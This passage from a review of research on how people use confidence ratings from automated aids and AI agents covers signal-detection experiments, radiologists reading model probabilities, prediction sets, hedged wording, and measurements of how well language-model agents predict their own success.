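In the experiments where ratings helped, low-rated advice from the icing aid or the alarm was usually wrong. In the other experiments, the vehicle and ship aids were still right more often than not when they gave a low rating.

| Experiment | Right at lowest rating | Right at highest rating | Overall benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | 25% | 89% | Yes |
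| Wiczorek and Manzey | 29% | 88% | Yes |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 60% | 90% | No |
| Pharmer and colleagues | 59% | 100% | No |

A pilot or plant worker could make good decisions from the rating alone, by accepting advice with a high rating and rejecting advice with a low one. In the vehicle and ship experiments, someone who used only the ratings should have accepted all the advice, so the ratings could help only people who combined them with their own view of the mission. Combining the two is harder. It is probably also the more common task, because few organisations would keep an agent whose lower-rated advice was usually wrong.

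Tatasciore and colleagues make a similar point about the icing study. They also suggest that ratings may be more useful when people have a second task and less time to check advice, as the plant workers did. The studies also differed in the number of participants and the kind of work, so these comparisons can't show which difference mattered most.

### Blue and orange dots

Vehicle missions have many parts, and people may misjudge the advice for many reasons. Bartlett and McCarley measured how well people combine an aid's judgement with their own, using the much simpler task of deciding whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. Across three experiments, about 110 people judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time.

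In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". Participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Given how the experimenters generated the numbers, 2.14 corresponds to odds of more than 600:1 that the aid is right, and 0.5 to odds of about 4.5:1.

People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by always following it. Adding a number to the aid's advice made no clear difference. The aid raised sensitivity (d′) by 0.55 when it gave only a colour. When it added a number, the gain was 0.48 in one experiment and 0.58 in another, where participants also won or lost points for each answer.

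Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with the predictions of seven strategies for combining the two judgements. The table gives the difference between each strategy's predicted d′ and the d′ people achieved, averaged over the three experiments.

| Strategy | Difference in d′ |
|---|---|
| Weigh the person's and the aid's evidence ideally | +1.00 |
| Give both equal weight | +0.92 |
| Shift the criterion ideally after the aid's choice of colour | +0.69 |
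| Answer "blue" only if both say blue | +0.46 |
| Follow whichever is more accurate | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin when the two disagree | −0.27 |

Following the aid in 93% of disagreements came closest, but people probably weren't doing that, because they leaned towards the aid's answer much less than it requires. They may instead have shifted their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In the pooled results, people moved it about 0.54 towards orange when the aid's answer was orange, while the ideal shift was 1.19. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this the "sluggish" version of the ideal strategy.

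The data fit equally well if each person followed the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, with that share varying widely from person to person. Bartlett and McCarley think a small shift in criterion is more plausible, since it would mean that people had a shared tendency. A person with a shifted criterion would overrule the aid more often when they had a strong impression of an image, while a person who defers at a fixed rate would not.

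People could have used the numbers well without difficult arithmetic. Suppose someone followed the aid whenever its number was above 0.5 and otherwise judged the image themselves. If they were right 84% of the time on their own, and their mistakes were unrelated to the aid's, they would be right about 96% of the time. That is almost as good as ideal weighting, and they would need to study only about 14 images in every 100.

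The participants may not have known what "2.14" meant, so *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested several ways of showing the aid's confidence. Some people saw the raw number, some a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, and some a percentage. In a further experiment, people saw the confidence in words, either alone or with a visual display. Performance was similar in every format and well below the ideal.

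This matters for the Army report's advice on numbers and graphics, because words or pictures should have helped if confusing numbers had been the main obstacle. Participants seem to have had trouble deciding how much weight to give the aid, whatever form its confidence rating took.

### Better aids, less efficient use

People also don't rely much more on an aid when it is much more accurate. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance, and the 60% aid did not. But people using the 60% aid came closest to what an ideal operator could have achieved with the same aid.

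The formula for the ideal criterion shows why the same reluctance to rely on an aid lowers accuracy much more when the aid is good than when it is poor. Someone with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time alone. Ideal use of an aid that is right 60% of the time would raise this only to about 85%, so ignoring that aid loses almost no accuracy. Ideal use of a 96% aid would raise it to about 97%.

Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty for 127 participants. Participants' performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In both cases, they relied on the aid less than they should have. The researchers describe the resulting loss of accuracy as substantial.

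Laboratory comparisons of agents can overstate how much a more accurate one will improve decisions. An organisation that replaces an 85% accurate aid with a 96% accurate one will probably see its decisions improve by less than the difference in accuracy suggests. If the new aid is more accurate than its operators and they can't tell when it is wrong, letting them overrule it freely may lose much of the benefit.

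### Why people underuse ratings

One explanation is that people trust their own judgement too much. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people ignored advice when they were more confident in themselves than in the system, especially in familiar situations. This would explain why participants who were right only 84% of the time on their own overruled a 93% aid. It would also explain poor use of aids on hard tasks, if people don't realise how much their own accuracy has dropped. But trusting themselves too much should also have made Tatasciore and colleagues' students too sceptical of the 60% advice, and it did not.

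Another explanation is that people lose trust after seeing errors, perhaps because they expect automation to be perfect. In a warehouse simulation that Zhang and colleagues describe, an aid was right 75% of the time for every group, but the experimenters told different groups that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Even people told the correct figure underestimated the aid's accuracy, and those told 90% came closer to the truth. An operator might similarly treat an accurate rating of 90% as if it were lower, particularly after seeing a highly confident recommendation fail.

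Visible errors can't be the whole explanation, because people's use of an aid fell furthest below the ideal when it was 96% accurate and made few errors. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) found no evidence that an aid's false alarms harmed performance more than its misses in a simulated baggage-screening task.

A third possible cause is the effort of combining evidence. To make perfect use of the dot aid's ratings of evidence strength, participants would have had to know how reliable their own impressions were, how the aid's numbers related to its accuracy, and how much weight to give each source when averaging them. Bartlett and McCarley doubt that choosing the weights was the main obstacle, since equal weights would have worked almost as well. They suggest that people avoided the small effort of reading and remembering the number for every image. Advice can also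 take time to process. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants sorted shapes into circles and ellipses. They were slower with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid, and an aid that was right 82% of the time made them no faster.

Effort doesn't explain everything either, because the students who had only two ratings to remember did use them. Their behaviour looks more like people's general tendency to react too little to strong evidence. They should have adjusted a little for a rating of 60% and a lot for one of 90%, and they adjusted too little only for 90%.

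If this is the main problem, operators need guidance on what to do at each rating more than they need a different display. An agreed rule for when to accept advice and when to check it would spare them weighing the evidence each time. But the rule would be dangerous if the ratings were wrong, or if the agent was highly confident because it lacked important information. So operators would also need to know which kinds of news, such as a change in the commander's wishes, should make them check even highly rated advice.

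## Experiments with advice from machine-learning and language models

In most of the experiments with confidence ratings, the researchers decided in advance how often the aid would be wrong and what ratings it would give. A trained model makes its own mistakes, which may occur on the same cases that people find hard. A low rating is then less useful, because the operator's own judgment is no better.

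### Shared mistakes

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment that showed this problem. In it, 72 online workers predicted whether people in US census records earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

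The ratings changed people's behaviour in the intended way. Participants without ratings switched to the model's prediction about equally often, whatever its confidence. Those with ratings switched much more often when its confidence was above 80%. But their final predictions were no more accurate than those of participants without ratings. People were right 65% of the time on their own, while the model was right 75% of the time and did better at every level of confidence. People who rejected a low-confidence prediction usually replaced it with a worse guess. When the model's confidence was high, most people already agreed with it, so trusting it more changed few answers.

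Suppose an agent advises on 100 cases and gives half of them a confidence of 90% and the other half 60%. Its ratings are accurate, so it is right in 45 of the confident cases and 30 of the doubtful ones. Two operators would each get 72 cases right without it:

| Correct answers | 50 confident cases | 50 doubtful cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Operator with the same weak spots | 45 | 27 | 72 |
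| Operator with different weak spots | 32 | 40 | 72 |

Both operators follow the agent when it is confident and their own judgement when it is not. The operator with different weak spots from the agent gets 45 + 40 = 85 cases right, more than the operator or the agent could alone. The operator with the same weak spots gets 45 + 27 = 72, and would have done better by always following the agent. That operator could still gain by overruling just some of the doubtful advice, but only if they know the right answer to some of the 20 cases the agent gets wrong and can tell which cases those are.

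Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that their result is explained by a lack of complementary errors, meaning errors that people and the model make on different cases, but they didn't test this directly. They told some participants that the model didn't know people's marital status, which the participants could see, and this made no significant difference. However, leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so it added little to the other details. Each of the eight conditions also had only nine participants, too few to detect a modest gain.

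An operator who watches the same foggy video as the agent will probably have trouble with the same images, but an operator who can radio the driver has a better chance of catching the agent's mistakes.

### Two experiments in which uncertainty helped

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reported a better result with a similar task. Its 272 participants predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000, and the model's accuracy was 80%.

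| What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The model's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and a confidence score for each case | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the model's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

People who saw a confidence score for each case did better on average than either people or the model alone. Behzad and colleagues report a statistically significant difference only from the group without AI. The 3.5-point difference between seeing the scores and seeing only the prediction is about twice its standard error, so it is a borderline result that could be due to chance. One likely reason for the better result is that people were nearly as accurate as the model, so they lost little when they relied on their own judgement instead.

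The researchers had also chosen the cases so that half of the model's mistakes came with a low confidence score. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who also saw the score rejected more of the wrong advice when the score was low, but accepted more of it when the score was high. If all of the model's mistakes had come with high scores, showing the scores would probably have done harm.

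In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) used three prediction tasks: people's income, whether they were good credit risks, and whether students would pass a course. To estimate the model's uncertainty, they made 100 slightly altered copies of each record and looked at how much the model's probabilities varied. The 445 participants in the first experiment made more accurate decisions when they saw this uncertainty than when they saw only the prediction, and their confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. A second experiment found similar performance with several ways of drawing the uncertainty, which is further evidence that the choice of format often matters little.

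It is less clear how good the displayed uncertainty was. Marusich and colleagues checked it against the true answers, which they acknowledge a deployed system couldn't do. They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (0 or 1). A prediction is wrong when its probability is on the wrong side of 50%, and its score is then always above 0.25. Wrong predictions were therefore almost bound to score badly, even if the display showed them as no more uncertain than right ones.

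### Radiologists and a model's probabilities

The most detailed evidence on how experts use a model's probabilities comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023). In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists examined chest X-rays from 324 past patients and gave the probability of various findings. For some patients they also saw the model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The model had used only the X-rays. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

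The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the model's but didn't make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. There was room for improvement, since a formula that combined the radiologists' probabilities with the model's was more accurate than either alone.

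The average combined gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the model gave a finding a probability near zero, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. More information can't make an ideal user less accurate, so the radiologists must have been using the probabilities incorrectly.

Agarwal and colleagues found that this formula described the radiologists' answers best:

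log-odds reported = 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the model's evidence) + 0.88 × log-odds from their own reading

An ideal user would give both terms a weight of 1, and the likelihood ratio would include only what the model added to the user's own reading. The radiologists gave the model's evidence much too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray, so they counted some evidence twice.

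Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding (odds of 1:9). A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 5%, and the model then gives 40% (odds of 2:3). If the model's answer is treated as independent evidence, its likelihood ratio is (2/3)/(1/9) = 6. With the weights above, the radiologist would report about 11%. But the model's 40% may be due to a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed and correctly judged harmless. In that case it adds no information, and the radiologist should have stayed at 5%.

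Giving the model too little weight could not by itself have made decisions worse, because people would still have moved in the right direction. Ignoring the overlap between the two sources can move them in the wrong direction. Treating the sources as independent implied an adjustment in the wrong direction in an estimated 22.5% of readings, where seeing the model's probabilities increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. In another 25% of readings, the implied adjustment was in the right direction and not too large, and the error fell by almost 10 points.

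Telling radiologists to trust the model more could therefore backfire. They would gain more when its prediction added new information, but would also be more easily misled when it only reflected what they already knew. Showing them which part of the image had influenced the model might help more, though this experiment didn't test that.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide each case, based on how the radiologists had behaved. The best policy was to leave some cases to the model and others to a radiologist working alone, and only rarely to give a radiologist the model's probabilities. Even when missing a condition would be extremely harmful, radiologists would handle only about half of the cases, mostly without the model. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they were shown the probabilities.

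These radiologists had seen 50 examples of the model's output but had little other experience with it, and they might have used it better with more practice. The model also dates from 2019, and a more accurate one would probably take over more cases, but radiologists would still need to know how much its evidence overlapped with theirs.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed the same experiment using 15 findings instead of the two main ones. On these, radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% without the model and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the model. The association was small and not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks. It makes sense, though, because people need to know how good their own judgement is to decide when to accept advice.

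### Prediction sets

If a vehicle on camera could be any of 20 types, an operator may want to know which types are still possible. A confidence score for a single answer doesn't show this, but a prediction set does, by listing every answer that remains plausible given the model's output. The designer chooses how often the set should contain the correct answer, for example 90% of the time. A longer list indicates more uncertainty.

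The usual way to build these lists is conformal prediction, which works with the probabilities of almost any model:

1. Collect cases with known answers that the model didn't see in training, such as 99 photographs of vehicles.
2. Give each photograph an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If it gave 70% to the right type of vehicle, the score is 0.3.
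3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, list every type that would have a score of 0.85 or less, which means every type with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new photograph a 70% probability of showing a truck, 20% a bus and 10% a tractor, the list contains the truck and the bus. The method works because the new photograph's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right answer is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the lists will be longer if the model is poor.

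The 90% is an average over all photographs. Suppose 80% of them are clear, and their lists contain the correct answer 95% of the time. The lists for the other 20%, taken in fog, then need to contain it only 70% of the time for the average to reach 90%. An operator who assumes that a list for a foggy photograph is 90% reliable would be overconfident about the hardest cases. The guarantee also fails if new photographs differ from those used to set the threshold, as they might in winter.

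Prediction sets are of little use for choosing between Plan A and Plan B. A set could contain A, B or both, but it couldn't show whether A's chance of success was above 84%.

Experiments on prediction sets have had mixed results. Jesse Cresswell and colleagues (2024) gave people lists of possible labels to help them label images and text. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists, although both contained the correct label equally often. This suggests that people benefit when the length of the list reflects the model's uncertainty.

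Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with the model's single best answer and with its top few answers. On easy images, people did no better with the sets than with the other displays, and sometimes worse. The sets had some advantage for images unlike those in the model's training data, especially when the sets were short. When the model is nearly always right, a single answer is probably enough, and a list gives people more to read and more chances to make a mistake.

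A later study by Cresswell and colleagues (2025) found that the lists improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others, and that making the lists equally reliable for every group widened the difference. Harder groups need longer lists to reach the same reliability, and longer lists are less helpful. A designer who requires 90% reliability for foggy photographs may therefore get lists that are too long to help anyone decide.

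Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez (2024) tested a stricter use of prediction sets in an experiment with 2,751 people. Participants who had to choose an answer from the set did better than those who could choose any answer, evidently because people too often went outside the set when it contained the correct answer. But people restricted to the set are certain to be wrong when the correct answer isn't in it, so an operator with important information that the agent lacks should be able to choose an answer outside the set.

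### Probabilities and written arguments

People can know that an answer is doubtful and still not know the right one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested several kinds of help with multiple-choice questions. One group of experiments used visual puzzles with a piece of a pattern missing, and another used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Each condition had 20 people and an AI that was right 60% of the time.

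On the visual puzzles, people were right 25% of the time alone and between 54% and 61% with the AI. Those who also saw its probability for each possible answer scored highest, but not significantly higher than those who saw only its prediction. On the logic questions, the differences were larger:

| Help with logic questions | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
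| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only people who saw the AI's explanation did better than the AI. They could follow its argument and look for the flaw, whereas a probability gave people nothing to check. To correct a mistake, people also had to pick the right answer from several remaining options.

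Explanations are not generally safer than probabilities. On the visual puzzles, people who read the AI's explanations corrected only 16% of its mistakes, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Explanations are probably easier to check when the question is about an argument. In a separate test by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. After the explanation, accuracy barely changed, at 49%, but people were more confident.

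### Hedged wording

Language models usually give their answers in prose, and readers judge how sure a model is from the way it writes. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in such answers with the models' own probabilities. People overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no better. People's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did.

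The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the models' probabilities. This brought people's confidence closer to the models' accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities contained useful information that was missing from the default wording.

In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

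Hedges help only if they appear in the right places. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person who can't see the board describes pieces to an AI model, which then tries to place the right ones. In recordings of this game, the model often repeated the person's vague description, giving no sign that it might have picked up the wrong piece.

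The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move. With the model's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong moves. With these changes, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones, and their sensitivity (d′) rose from roughly zero to about 1.0.

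The researchers knew which moves were wrong, so they could place hedges better than any real system could. In another condition, they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty estimates. Given one right move and one wrong one, these estimates were higher for the wrong move only about 55% of the time. People still paid attention to the hedges, but they made no better decisions, and a badly placed hedge could lead them to reject a good move. The main obstacle was the quality of the model's estimates, not people's ability to understand the hedges.

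Kim and colleagues reported an improvement in accuracy with hedges in their experiment, but Poelitz and colleagues describe it as showing that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. Both experiments suggest that a designer should check where hedges would appear in an agent's messages before adding them.

An agent can also ask a question when it is unsure which piece the operator means. A question such as "Do you mean the light or the dark pink spiral?" shows the operator what the agent is unsure about and lets them resolve it. The models that Poelitz and colleagues tested rarely did this. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 in 16.7%.

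### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A long answer may contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others, and a single uncertainty rating can't show which ones to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marking uncertainty in more detail would help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

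One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's reasoning with an uncertainty value for each step, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
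| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often, but this was mostly response bias. They accepted about 6 percentage points more of its right answers and 6 to 11 points more of its wrong ones, depending on which of the paper's two sets of estimates one uses. The shading may have made the unshaded words look more reliable than they were. It was also based on the probability the model gave each word, which can be low simply because there are several good ways to phrase the same fact.

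By contrast, people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps were less sure of their own answers, yet they followed links in only 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty. They also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources, but people who saw it were no more accurate than the others. Loft and colleagues' more transparent vehicle aid had much the same effect.

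People with the diagram did at least search more often when the model was wrong than when it was right. The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effects of other display features, because the model produced the word ratings and the other ratings in different ways, and the graphics differed too. The model's ratings were probably poor, since language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Better ratings might have made the detailed displays more useful.

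The loss of outside checking is the most worrying result for operators, because an agent can't mark gaps in its information that it hasn't detected. A display that marks doubtful steps should therefore make outside checks easier, for example by putting the relevant source next to each step.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and results were better when people and AI created something, such as a piece of writing.

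People and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference overall, and neither did explanations.

The average for confidence displays combines ratings that could have changed decisions with others that couldn't, so it doesn't prove that the displays are always useless. The experiments also came out between 2020 and 2023, before the current models. AI is now better than people at more tasks, so there are probably more operators whose involvement lowers accuracy. But "whichever is better alone" is a demanding standard, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI will be better. It may also need a person to supply information or decide how much a loss matters.

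One alternative is to use the AI's confidence to decide who handles a case, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend for X-rays. Cohen and colleagues tried a version of this with the answers from their visual puzzles. People who saw the AI's probabilities and decided for themselves were right 60.5% of the time. A rule that took the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise, would have been right 69.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated the second figure afterwards from the same group's answers, so the rule still needs a test with new participants. The result suggests that people didn't use all the information in the probabilities they saw.

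## Measurements of whether agents' own probabilities can be believed

Hedges based on a model's own uncertainty estimates didn't improve people's decisions, because those estimates were a poor guide to which moves were right. Success is harder to predict for an agent that works for many minutes, since it depends on dozens of steps the agent hasn't taken yet. A display can only show the probability the agent supplies, so designers need to know how accurate that probability is.

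### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to get a confidence rating from a language-model agent is to ask for one. A rating before the work can help an operator decide whether to delegate the task, a rating during the work can help them decide when to step in, and a rating afterwards can help them decide whether to accept the result. Designers can ask the working agent or a second copy of the model that only inspects the work.

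*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares this with other methods. Software can use the probability the model gave each word it wrote, but many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. Software can also run the task several times and check whether the answers agree, which multiplies the cost. Or it can learn to predict success from records of earlier tasks, if someone has checked how those tasks turned out. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tests a predictor of this last kind, which uses the model's internal activations as the model chooses each action.

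A single confidence rating can be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague. Matsnev had agents rate their confidence in their next action and, separately, how incomplete the request was. Half of the tasks deliberately left out details. In a household text game, agents that gave both ratings had a 73% higher F1 score for asking for clarification than agents that gave a single rating. The F1 score penalises both missed and needless questions.

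### Scoring ten predictions

Suppose an agent gives five tasks a 90% chance of success and another five a 70% chance. Three of the first five succeed, and none of the second five do.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the ratings are from the actual success rates. It sorts predictions into groups with similar ratings, takes the gap between the average rating and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

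ECE = 5/10 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 5/10 × |0.70 − 0| = 0.50

The AUROC measures ranking. Three successes and seven failures make 21 pairs. The success has the higher rating in 15 pairs and the same rating in 6, which count as half:

AUROC = (15 + 3) / 21 = 0.86

These ratings rank the tasks well, but they are 50 percentage points too high on average. An operator could use them to decide which tasks to check first, but not to calculate expected value. If the agent gave all ten tasks a 30% chance instead, the ECE would be 0 and the AUROC 0.5.

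ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, point out that ECE also depends on how researchers group the ratings. They prefer the Brier score, which needs no groups. But the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.41 for the ratings that rank well and 0.21 for the constant 30%. It can therefore favour a rating that gives no help in choosing between tasks.

### Coding agents that expect to succeed

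Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that usually require changes to several files. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code or from a review of the finished repair. In another version of the review, the researchers told this copy to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
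|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than ordinary reviews did, although they used less information. The difference was not statistically significant for any one model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair falsely reassures the reviewer. In one case, the early estimate of success was 45% because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing tidy code for that setting, the reviewer estimated an 82% chance of success, but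 the repair failed.

Looking for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models, at about twice the cost of an ordinary review. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by about the same amount. With the other two, it lowered the estimates for bad repairs more than those for good ones, which is a real gain in discrimination if it holds in a larger sample.

Agreement among several models is not reliable evidence that their predictions are correct. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the attempt on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

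Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its actual success rate. The fall was almost as large for repairs that failed as for those that succeeded, so a falling estimate would have been a poor reason to interrupt.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents for a rating after every action and found a different trend. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models tested discriminated significantly better at the end than at the start.

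Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of coding contracts, each of which earned the model $1 if it succeeded and cost it $1 if it failed. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. The models' choices were consistent with their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many models accepted too many contracts. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts and earned more, but their stated probabilities fell much less than the share of contracts they accepted. An agent's choices can therefore become more cautious while its displayed confidence stays too high.

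### Confidence during a long search

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They used five models with downloadable weights (two sizes of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) and three sets of questions. Two sets had questions about obscure facts, in English or Chinese, and the third was Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level academic questions.

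Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. The ratings barely predicted which attempts would fail, with an average AUROC of no more than 0.60. At the end, average confidence was 65% and the AUROC was 0.85, but the ECE was still 0.34. The final ratings therefore ranked answers well but were much too high, as in the ten-task example.

Agents often drop one line of search and start another, which helps explain why the early ratings were so poor. On the English web questions, 87% of attempts included at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 changes. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon has little bearing on its final answer.

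If an operator stops every attempt rated below 90% at the halfway point, about 64% of the stopped attempts would have failed, compared with 62% of all attempts, so the rule is little better than stopping attempts at random. Applied to finished answers, the same rule catches 76% of the failures, and 88% of the answers it flags are wrong. Restarting after a low final rating also gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps.

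Early ratings were more useful for command-line tasks, where the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78. Actions there change files and settings, so an agent can't abandon its earlier choices as easily.

Final ratings distinguished right from wrong results much better in these searches than in Kaddour and colleagues' reviews of code. One likely reason is that a search agent may find a page that confirms its answer, while the code reviewers weren't allowed to run tests. The models also differed, so we can't determine the cause from this comparison.

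### Are newer models better?

Newer agents still overestimate their chances, but some do so by much less. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models for their chance of success before they started command-line tasks. The gap between predicted and actual success was:

| Model | Easier set (TBLite) | Harder set (Terminal-Bench 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
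| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 is a large model, while the other two are small enough to run on a personal computer. Part of its advantage is that it succeeds more often, about 73% of the time on the easier set, which leaves less room for overestimation. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32.

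More thinking time doesn't seem to correct agents' overconfidence. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their scores on average, and that the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on this. Giving them more information improved their calibration.

Leading models look much better calibrated on single questions. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points too low. Some models tested a month earlier had been overconfident by almost 30 points. But newer models aren't always better calibrated. Of the 15 models ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions, the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated. Judging one picture is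 also very different from predicting the result of a long task, so good calibration on such tests is weak evidence that an agent will be well calibrated.

### Correcting the numbers

The cheapest correction uses the agent's record. If tasks marked 90% have succeeded 60% of the time, the display can show 60%. With limited data, a smooth formula works better than a separate correction for each rating. Platt scaling, a common method, fits two numbers, a and b, to past outcomes:

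corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

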